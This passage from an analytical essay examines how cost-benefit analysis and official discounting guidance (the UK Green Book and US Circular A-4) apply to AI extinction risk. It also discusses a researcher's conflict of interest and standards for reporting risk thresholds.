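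Shulman and Thornley conclude nearly the opposite about cost-benefit analysis. They think it suits a democracy better than longtermism does, because it relies on what citizens would pay for their own safety. Their argument answers part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint, since nobody has to accept an unusual theory about future people. But what citizens would pay determines only the value of safety. The probability of disaster comes partly from Toby Ord's personal estimates, which no voter chose. Relying on these estimates is less of a problem for a safety budget, which a legislature can change the following year, than for a developer's decision to launch.

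### Jones and Anthropic

Jones has disclosed that he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic starting on 30 June 2026. His main papers on AI and extinction appeared between 2023 and 2025, so the job can't have funded them. The job still gives readers a reason to look carefully at what he publishes from now on and at how the company uses his earlier work.

It isn't obvious which way the interest would bias Jones's work. A high cutoff for acceptable risk could help an AI company defend a launch, while a large recommended safety budget could bring public money to the company's researchers or burden smaller competitors. His models have produced both kinds of result.

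Readers can check some of this work, such as the units in his spending model, without knowing his motives. Disclosure is more useful for judging choices that can't be checked this way, such as which question to model and which benefits to include. A modeller who always studied how much risk a new technology could justify, and never how much a delay could save, might make no mathematical mistakes and still give a one-sided picture.

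### What official guidance says

Governments publish rules for weighing costs and benefits, but those rules were not designed for extinction. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book* discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. That rate combines 2 percentage points for rising incomes, 0.5 for impatience, and 1 for "catastrophic risk", meaning events that would wipe out a policy's benefits or change them beyond prediction.

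A 1% yearly risk would add up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. The category includes events that ruin a project without killing everyone, so it would be wrong, though easy, to report this as the British government's forecast of human extinction. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the same government used 0.1% a year for extinction, or about 10% over a century.

The *Green Book* also gives later benefits less weight by using a fixed 1% for catastrophic risk. That is reasonable for a bridge, which has no effect on the risk. But an official assessing a programme to prevent catastrophes would have to let the programme change that 1%, or the analysis would leave out the programme's main benefit.

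In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4. A 2023 revision lowered the standard discount rate to 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw it and restore the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. Under the 2003 version, agencies may test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. They are also expected to formally analyze uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion.

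The guidance for agencies has no special procedure for extinction, but its advice on effects that can't be priced is useful here. Agencies should list those effects and, where possible, work out how large they would have to be to change the decision. The AI research that Shulman and Thornley consider passes such a test if it has at least a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the chance is that high.

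### Standards for publishing a result

Anyone who publishes one of these results should give a range instead of the most striking number. A speaker with only one sentence for Jones's first model can say that the accepted risk ranges from zero to one in three, depending on assumptions nobody can verify. If the result uses a probability, the speaker should say in the same sentence what event the probability covers, by when, and whether anyone measured it.

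The values a model omits belong next to its result, not in a later section on limitations. Bostrom's 97% could appear as "97%, if only the remaining years of people alive today matter, and the choice is now or never". This wording is clumsy but much harder to misuse than the bare number.

Anyone who publishes a result should also state who bears the risk and who receives the gain. The sentence "Society would accept a 5% risk" leaves out that the same gamble can be worth taking for people who gain a lot but not for people who gain little, and that nobody asked either group whether they would accept it.

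Nobody should present a risk below the cutoff as permission to go ahead. It means only that the gains outweigh the losses the model includes. Before going ahead, a developer would still have to justify the probability estimate, account for the losses left out, and show that it had the authority to expose everyone else to the danger. If the estimated risk is above the cutoff even when the model counts the gains generously, the project fails on terms that favour it.
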